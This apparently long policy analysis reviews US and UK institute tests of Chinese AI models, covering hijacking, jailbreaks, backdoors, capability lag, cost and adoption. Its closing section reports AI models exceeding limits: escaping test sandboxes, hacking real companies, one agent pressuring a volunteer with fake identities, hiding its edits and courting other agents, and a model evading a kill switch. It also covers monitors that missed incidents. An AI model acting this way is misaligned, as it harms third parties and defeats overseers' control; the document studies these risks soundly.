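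CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it would hinder an attacker, much as bad advice held back novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. The hacking evidence is stronger because CAISI also measured skill. It found GLM-5.2 as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anyone could now download GLM-5.2 and remove its remaining refusals.

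Part of the gap in safeguards comes from the way CAISI ran the models. It tested the American models with their companies' added filters and the Chinese models without any. People who pay for the American service or host the Chinese model would normally get them this way, so the comparison is useful to buyers, but less useful for judging which developers trained their models more carefully. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

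### Party narratives

For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and asked them in English and Chinese. It scored each answer by the share of misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points it agreed with. CAISI ran its own copies of the model, so the bias came from the model itself and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

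CAISI then expanded the questions and tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. It was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but less censored in English. Because the questions changed, these scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report, so the higher percentages are not evidence that the problem had grown. The English result also weakens the claim in CNAS's report that alignment with the party was "deepening with every new model".

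A foreign influence campaign aimed at Americans would presumably work in English, where K2 Thinking's score was low. The pattern suggests much of the bias comes from Chinese-language training text, China's domestic rules for developers, or both. CAISI's test can't separate these causes.

American companies also train their models on Chinese text. Research reported by Fortune (2026), including a paper in *Nature* on Chinese media in an open training dataset, suggested that China's information controls also affect Western models. The researchers found no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. CAISI's figures of 2–3% for American models are consistent with a small effect of this kind.

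NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, got much higher rates than CAISI. It found that DeepSeek repeated false claims sponsored by the Chinese state 40% of the time overall and 50% of the time in Mandarin. Mistral, a French chatbot, and You.com, an American one, each did so 38% of the time, and ChatGPT had the lowest rate at 13%. These rates measure something different from CAISI's, since NewsGuard counted responses that repeated particular false claims. The results support the finding that DeepSeek does worse than leading American models, but they also show that non-Chinese models can repeat a good deal of Chinese propaganda.

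A school or newspaper would want to know that its model avoids certain subjects. It is harder to say whether any of this threatens national security, because CAISI measured what the models wrote but did not test whether anyone believed it. Its published GLM-5.2 assessment included no results on political narratives.

### Nobody reported a backdoor

Lutnick and the White House had both told CAISI to look for backdoors. Its published findings on DeepSeek, K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 do not mention a backdoor or a test designed to find one.

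CAISI wrote that hijacked agents had stolen login credentials. Its own testers had planted the instructions the agents followed, so the finding was that DeepSeek's model was vulnerable to hijacking by a third party. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that DeepSeek itself had stolen the credentials.

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models without the usual refusals, complained of online panic about China spying through its models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a "hit piece" and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He invited readers to run DeepSeek on their own computers and watch their network traffic, saying they would see the model send nothing.

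Hartford was right about the evidence, but his test would detect only one kind of threat. A model with a backdoor might write good code for most people but insecure code when the prompt contains a particular word, without ever contacting its maker. If a company connects a model to its email or a web browser, the model also has a way to send data out. People who run the model locally can be fairly confident that their prompts stay on their machine, but neither this nor CAISI's silence shows whether the model has hidden behaviour.

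DeepSeek's online service carries a different risk, because users may send sensitive material to servers in China, which Hartford agreed was a real concern. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys in it, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). This is a good reason to keep the service off government phones, but the finding was public eight months before CAISI reported, and CAISI did not test the service. LaHood's bill may well have been sensible, but the strongest evidence for it did not come from CAISI.

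### Cost and popularity

The other two findings in the DeepSeek evaluation had little to do with the models' security. CAISI reported that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek had lower list prices, but CAISI measured the cost of completing whole tasks, and Ticong noted that V3.1's slower, repeated attempts offset much of its price advantage.

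CAISI compared the cost of completed work and explained why it had paired those two models, so Hartford's objection that it gave no method for a claim about cost per token is unfair. But one pair of models is weak support for NIST's heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". A business that runs V3.1 on its own machines would also have different costs from one that pays by use.

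Adoption matters more to the security case, because a weak model does harm only if people use it. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. That starting point is the month DeepSeek released R1, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. In its first four weeks, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That was about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month.

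Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) reproduced some of CAISI's adoption data in *Beyond DeepSeek* but warned that nobody has a full picture of adoption, because people can run open models on their own equipment. Download counts don't distinguish a model used in a hospital's records system from one sitting unused on a student's laptop.

Chinese models were spreading quickly but unevenly. In the first month after release, K2 Thinking was downloaded about 10% as often as R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had roughly twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month, or more.

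### Chinese or just open

Hartford's better criticism was that CAISI tested no open models from Meta or Mistral, which he argued would have shown the same weaknesses. He was wrong to suggest that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since it included gpt-oss, which did better on the security tests. But one non-Chinese open model is not enough to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open.

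Later test results are mixed. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was safer than those three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 are Chinese, but Nemotron 3 Ultra is American, so openness may explain part of the gap that CAISI found.

Hartford also wrote that gpt-oss was very easy to jailbreak. Cisco found some support for this when it tested a smaller, related version. Single requests got past its safeguards 18% of the time, but attacks spread over several messages succeeded 92% of the time. An American model can look safe or unsafe depending on the attack, so there is good reason not to rely on the same jailbreak for every model. By the time it tested GLM-5.2, CAISI had switched to choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model.

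Private security firms found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models before CAISI did, reporting in January 2025 that R1 would readily break its own rules. In another early test, R1 ranked 17th of 19 models at resisting planted instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*. Security firms profit from alarming results, but they had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over DeepSeek.

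UK AISI avoided part of the problem by grouping DeepSeek's models with other open-weight models when it compared the cyber skills of open and closed models. This grouping works for assessing the risk of criminal misuse, where it matters most that anyone can download the model, but it would work less well for propaganda or backdoors, which depend on who made the model.

CNAS made a similar distinction while arguing for a tougher policy. It accepted that any capable system without good safeguards carries some of the same risks, but thought the most serious ones came from China's political system. CAISI's strongest results, on hijacking and jailbreaks, concern weak safeguards. It found much smaller differences in political answers, which were its evidence for the risks that come from China's political system.

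### Lutnick's reading and the buyer's

CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said that American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The scores don't support a claim that broad. V3.1 scored 55% to gpt-oss's 43% on one software engineering benchmark, and it beat Opus 4 on two mathematics tests. The only foreign models CAISI tested were DeepSeek's, so the results couldn't show anything about French or Canadian ones. DeepSeek also released V3.2 in the week the evaluation came out.

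Lutnick combined the claim that DeepSeek's models perform poorly with the claim that they are a security risk. If the models are bad at hacking, they are a poor choice for an American software company, but they are also less useful to a criminal. CNAS instead argued that Chinese models are dangerous because of what they can do, whether or not American models are better. Both could be right about different risks. But if weak and strong performance both count as evidence that Chinese AI is a threat, a government learns little about the threat from testing performance.

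Hartford concluded that the evaluation was industrial policy in disguise. His own work gives him a stake in open models, but his suspicion was reasonable because Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of both testing foreign AI and promoting American AI. Hartford also objected that nobody outside CAISI could check the private benchmarks, and that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. Both objections are fair, although publishing the benchmark questions would let developers train on them.

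In defense of CAISI's staff, much of their work can be checked, and some of it was inconvenient for American companies. They published a long account of their methods, and many of the benchmarks were public. NIST disclosed that GPT-5 had solved Cybench puzzles three times by finding the answers online, while neither of the two DeepSeek models checked had done so. After reporting DeepSeek's weaknesses in 2025, the staff also reported GLM-5.2's strengths in 2026. An office that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left these things out.

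Meinhardt and colleagues cited CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own reports, and urged readers to treat developers' scores with caution. A government laboratory that repeats the tests is therefore useful even to people who don't care about rivalry with China.

Federal agencies could use the results when they buy AI. NIST announced an agreement for CAISI to support the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, in testing models at the point of purchase. But the results would have to arrive in time. CAISI published its findings on K2 Thinking five weeks after the model's release and its findings on GLM-5.2 after a month, while CNAS wanted risk assessments within 72 hours. A buyer who relied on the DeepSeek figures in the meantime would have wrongly expected GLM-5.2 to be easy to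 hijack with well-known attacks.

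## Evidence about economic competition with China

In June 2025 Lutnick gave CAISI four jobs that serve American industry more directly than they protect the public. He wanted it to compare American AI with adversaries' systems, track the adoption of foreign models, help secure American dominance of technical standards, and oppose burdensome foreign rules.

CAISI can find out whether American or Chinese models lead by running the same tests on both, but its other tasks need evidence that tests can't provide. To track adoption, it needs data on which models companies run and how hard those models would be to replace. The case for its standards work rests on the assumption that standards change what customers buy, and checking that requires sales or usage data. An official who calls a foreign rule burdensome needs an estimate of what the rule costs and what harm it prevents.

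### Turning test scores into months

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. Here each AI model is a student and each benchmark task is an exam question. CAISI gives every model i an ability θi and every task j a difficulty δj, and assumes that:

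P(model i solves task j) = σ(θi − δj)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

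10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time (14 ÷ 15). The difference looks smaller across a whole benchmark, because the benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can solve.

V4 was much closer to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model that scored 749. CAISI gave 95% margins of 28 points for V4 and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the models is:

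√(28² + 46²) ≈ 54

The measured difference is 51 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 105. V4 may be somewhat better than GPT-5.4 mini or no better.

CAISI estimates the lag by plotting each model's score against its release date and drawing a straight line through each country's record-setting models. The lag is the distance between the two lines along the time axis. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The American frontier had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4's score changes the lag by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of tests does.

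### Two months or eight

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, so a mistake in running the model is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The scores on CAISI's nine benchmarks suggest a better explanation:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
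|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 points |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 points |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 points |
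| Three mathematics tests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% | 0–3 points |

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and far behind on three, which DeepSeek's report left out. Two of those three, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use non-public tasks, which developers can't easily train on. The mathematics tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Anyone who relied mainly on the lower half of the table would put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek did.

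CAISI also disagreed with another Chinese developer, Z.ai, which described GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This suggests that developers' own figures are too generous, but that conclusion depends a good deal on PortBench, which CAISI built and outsiders can't check. V4's score on the hacking puzzles is less certain than the other scores, because CAISI estimated it from only some of the puzzles.

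CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly, but any list involves judgement. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, with three. On some tasks it also limited how much text a model could process, regardless of the text's price, which may have held back cheap models that need more words to reach an answer. A company using the models for mathematics would see almost no lag, while one using them to rewrite software might see a lag of more than eight months.

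The choice of tests also makes it hard to track the lag over time. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so the lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six. But CAISI no longer reported results for ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 did worst, so some of the drop may come from the change in tests.

The May comparison also covered only publicly released models. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but had not made it generally available. When CAISI included it in July, Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Counting unreleased American models would therefore lengthen China's lag in hacking, unless Chinese developers also have stronger unreleased models. Public models are the right comparison for studying the market, but an intelligence agency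 would also want to know about unreleased ones.

### Other estimates of the lag

Many other researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This gap approximates China's lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But it could overstate the lag if Chinese companies keep their strongest models private.

In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index of general ability, which implied that the gap would disappear on 3 December. Dborin, who founded an AI company, doubted this and repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks. The average gap had stayed at just under five months throughout, and much of the models' total improvement had been in coding. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and the American open-weight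 model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can finish. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up if both trends continued. Dborin's flat average suggests instead that the gap is not closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against using one set of benchmarks for all historical models, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most models score near the top of an old test, for example, the gap on that test shrinks even if the leaders are still pulling away on harder tasks.

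Estimates for hacking also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same company.

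Release dates add noise to all of these figures. China's lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows with each American release until the next Chinese one. Mozilla similarly described the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months, which is enough to say that the United States was ahead in 2026 but is weak evidence of whether its lead was growing or shrinking.

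### Cheaper on five benchmarks out of seven

CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as capable and did not cost much more per token. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025 NIST had reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, so the new result was less welcome to the administration.

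The list prices help explain why the results varied. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4, compared with OpenAI's $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, but it charged more for new input, at $1.74 against $0.75. A job that used a million tokens of each would cost about the same with either model, at $5.22 with V4 and $5.25 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was therefore cheaper for jobs that were mostly output, and GPT-5.4 mini for jobs that were mostly new input. V4 also had an advantage when a job kept reusing the same text, because DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for stored input.

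CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

Cost may matter more to economic competition than a lag of several months in capability. A company that sorts customer complaints doesn't need the best model, and may choose one that is only as capable as last year's if it is cheap. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

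### What American companies use

On 20 November 2026, two Republican House chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

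The chairmen used three companies as examples. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
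- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Chinese one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

These cases are better evidence of adoption than download counts because the companies used the models in real products. Such adoption is hard to track, however. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so an analyst looking for payments to China would have missed it.

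But three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen called their examples "illustrative, not exhaustive". Their broader evidence included the finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* puts the share of American AI startups using Chinese open models at about 80%, but attributes this only to "some estimates". Even accurate figures of this kind wouldn't be good evidence of how much companies depend on Chinese models. For example, DoorDash's 25 model families could represent as little as $125,000 of computing in total, or much more.

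The chairmen argued that Chinese AI could become as hard to remove as Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on without disclosing where it came from. Composer 2 is a good example.

The evidence that these models are hard to replace is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms or Beijing restricts exports. The company would lose access to newer versions, and at the recent pace of progress its old copy would soon be out of date. By then the company might prefer an American model, if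 a good one were available at the right price.

The chairmen also found that a Chinese military tender had required DeepSeek, and pointed out that major American companies used some of the same model families as the Chinese military. This is evidence that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but using the same models as Airbnb doesn't give it access to Airbnb's servers.

The chairmen attributed the spread of Chinese models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent ranking they had seen, behind six Chinese ones. If the chairmen are right about the causes, the obvious remedy is a better American open model, and they called for a national effort to build one. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations also included systematic testing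 of Chinese models. Testing would help buyers understand the risks, but wouldn't give them a cheaper American model.

### Whether tests and standards change what people buy

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said that the Commerce Department would ensure American leadership in AI partly "by setting the standards", as MeriTalk reported. He didn't explain how standards would do this. A common standard could plausibly increase adoption by giving a test they can trust to buyers who can't judge a model themselves. It could also lower sellers' costs by replacing several sets of requirements with one.

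Neither effect favours American companies in particular. A Chinese developer can also build a model that passes, and a fair test will then help it sell that model. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it, and Z.ai could use that finding in its advertising. A standard would produce American dominance only if American companies met it sooner or more cheaply than their rivals, or if the people who wrote it biased it towards American companies. A biased standard would be less useful to buyers, and it would be harder to persuade other countries to adopt it.

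The chairmen also suggested standards with a more modest purpose: a common way to record where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Anysphere's customers could have learned from such a list that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. This is a good argument that the list would inform buyers, but it doesn't show whether the information would change their minds.

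Their investigation provides limited evidence on this. NIST warned in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models had security weaknesses, and 14 months later the chairmen found that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. But the warning may have had some effect. The main examples of Chinese models at Airbnb came from Alibaba and those at Anysphere came from Moonshot, not DeepSeek, and perhaps more companies would have chosen DeepSeek if CAISI had found no problems with it. A proper study would track a model's use before and after CAISI reported on it, and compare that with the use of similar models CAISI had not tested.

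Better testing might also help a company win customers without increasing economic growth. If a hospital buys an American model instead of an equally useful Chinese one, the American developer gains revenue but the hospital is no more productive. Testing would increase growth only if it led organisations to use AI that they would otherwise have avoided, or to choose models that worked better.

Lutnick gave no estimate of what burdensome foreign rules cost. The chairmen's proposals could make such rules harder to oppose. The chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, because models are hard to trace and may be hard to replace. A European government could make the same argument about American models, and CAISI would then have to oppose a restriction similar to the ones Congress was considering.

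### A large lead and a shrinking one

In September 2025, Lutnick cited a large American lead, claiming that American AI "dominates", although MeriTalk quoted CAISI's disclaimer that including a model in the comparison did not "assert their superiority over any other model". By November 2026, the chairmen were arguing that the lead had shrunk. They wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity, and recommended more testing.

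The chairmen's evidence doesn't show that the lead had shrunk much. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the lag had fallen from six months to five. The chairmen argue more convincingly that a five-month lead may be too short to be safe.

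They also argued that much of China's progress came from copying. American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of collecting huge numbers of answers from American models and using them to train their own. If copying does explain much of the progress, the lag partly reflects how long copying takes, and Chinese companies might find it harder to overtake American ones than to follow them. CAISI's scores can't show whether a model was copied, because they measure what it can do and not how it learned.

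A lead on benchmarks is also a narrow measure of economic strength. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that China gains industrial data by using AI across its factories. Open models reduce the computing power this takes, so China could build an advantage there even if American controls on advanced chips succeed. CAISI's tests of puzzles, software and mathematics would probably not detect this advantage.

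Lutnick and the chairmen reached much the same conclusion despite holding opposite views of the size of the US lead over China, so the case for an institute can't depend on that size. The size does affect how fast the institute has to work, because the early warning promised in the Action Plan lasts only as long as the lead.

The British and American institutes published joint test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot planned to make it available for download by 27 July. NIST reported that K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier. K3 was still much weaker than the leading American models. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best of them reached 28.5. It also failed to gain the ability to run its own code on the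 target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20.

Because they worked quickly, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. This made the margin of error wider than for any other model in the comparison, but governments had the warning four days before K3 was due to be available for download.

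## What became of the loss-of-control argument

On 21 July 2026, two days before the British and American institutes published their results for Kimi K3, OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of a sealed test environment. The models had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No spy or criminal had told them to do this, so the case resembled loss of control, the danger that Sunak had listed last in 2023 and Lutnick had left off his list in 2025.

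### The work Britain kept

UK AISI kept studying loss of control after its renaming, as Kyle's letter of February 2025 had implied it would. The research agenda it published that May included autonomous systems among the risks to study. It also covered alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and control (limiting the damage a system can do when alignment fails).

The institute's spending on outside research is better evidence of its priorities than its name is. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Its partners included Canada's AI institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million.

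The institute also measured abilities that a system would need to escape human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) at 60% in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. The institute still thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests don't measure whether a model is disposed to escape control, which the 2023 discussion paper had also considered necessary for loss of control.

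In the United States, loss of control remained a topic mainly in research on interpretability, control and robustness (whether a system keeps working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), which the Action Plan backed for defence purposes. Lutnick's instruction to look for covert, malicious behaviour covered only adversaries' systems.

### What staged tests can show

In 2023 the evidence on loss of control was mostly expert opinion and written scenarios. Over the next two years researchers relied more on laboratory tests, in which they gave a model a goal, put an obstacle in its way and checked whether it deceived people or broke rules. The share-trading simulation shown at the Bletchley summit was an early example.

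Critics object that such settings are too contrived to reveal much about ordinary use. The researchers choose the pressure and the temptation, and they may leave the model no honest way out. A model that misbehaves in 70% of runs under those conditions might never do so in an office. The model might also be continuing an implausible story as the story seems to invite. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, some of them at UK AISI, compared research on AI scheming with 1970s studies that seemed to show apes learning human language. They argued that both relied on anecdotes and read human motives into behaviour.

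The usual reply is that a staged test can show that a behaviour is possible, even if it can't show how common it is. Staging also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that it knew models could cheat at. In simulations, this model would break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run a model, and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. All of them faced the same simulated situations, so the artificial setting can't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training makes a model more dangerous, but it doesn't show what any model would do outside a simulation.

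### Test runs that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six.

In each case, Anthropic had given the model a hacking puzzle and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking. In September Anthropic published a longer analysis, for which it restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw.

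| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | What it did in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took login details and data | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
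| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | First concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it recognised the mistake | Usually continued the attack |

Anthropic's interpretation changed over the summer. In July it judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It was somewhat optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. At the end of August it added that the models had shown what it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September it admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The reruns also suggested that the research model had stopped partly by luck.

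There is fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the preceding task, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no attack to finish.

Anthropic had by then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The company concluded that the models had never pursued goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

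That conclusion covers only those four incidents. In a separate case at UK AISI, also involving Mythos 5, agents did cooperate and one tried to hide its actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and some later agents found and used what it had left behind. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

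UK AISI had run its task 122 times on seven models, and agents had acted outside the limits it had set in 10 of those runs. One of the 10 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine involved Mythos 5 and made up 21% of that model's 43 runs, compared with about one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often this happens. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs probably gave agents no way out of the test environment. UK AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents built on the work of others.

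Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

### Faulty tests, reckless models or loss of control

Bad test design explains much of what happened. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. UK AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. Management may share the blame at OpenAI. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about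 security months before the Hugging Face attack.

But a faulty test only gives a model the opportunity to do harm. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, and some of the British agents broke the limits even with correct instructions. OpenAI's models had to exploit a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment.

Most of this behaviour therefore looks more like recklessness than bad luck. The models kept trying to finish the exercise without giving enough weight to the damage they might do. Anthropic had seen milder forms in earlier tests, such as a model that rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business. Those staged tests had identified the right kind of fault, but the company admitted that its checks before release had not revealed anything this severe. The artificial tests had made a model look safer than it was, whereas critics usually worry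 that such tests exaggerate danger.

The incidents also meet the definition of loss of control if the models acted outside human direction and people couldn't readily correct or stop them. The models did act outside human direction, because people had told them to attack something, but not these targets.

It is less clear whether the incidents meet the second half of the definition. UK AISI shut down its agents within about an hour of finding the problem, but by then they had been misbehaving on and off for up to three days. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching the records of past runs, and it learned of the January one in August. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the attacks. TechSpot reported a more worrying case in September, in which OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. If that report is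 right, the case fits the definition better than any of the Claude incidents.

Supervision is also difficult because people can't read everything that agents do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old records, those that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

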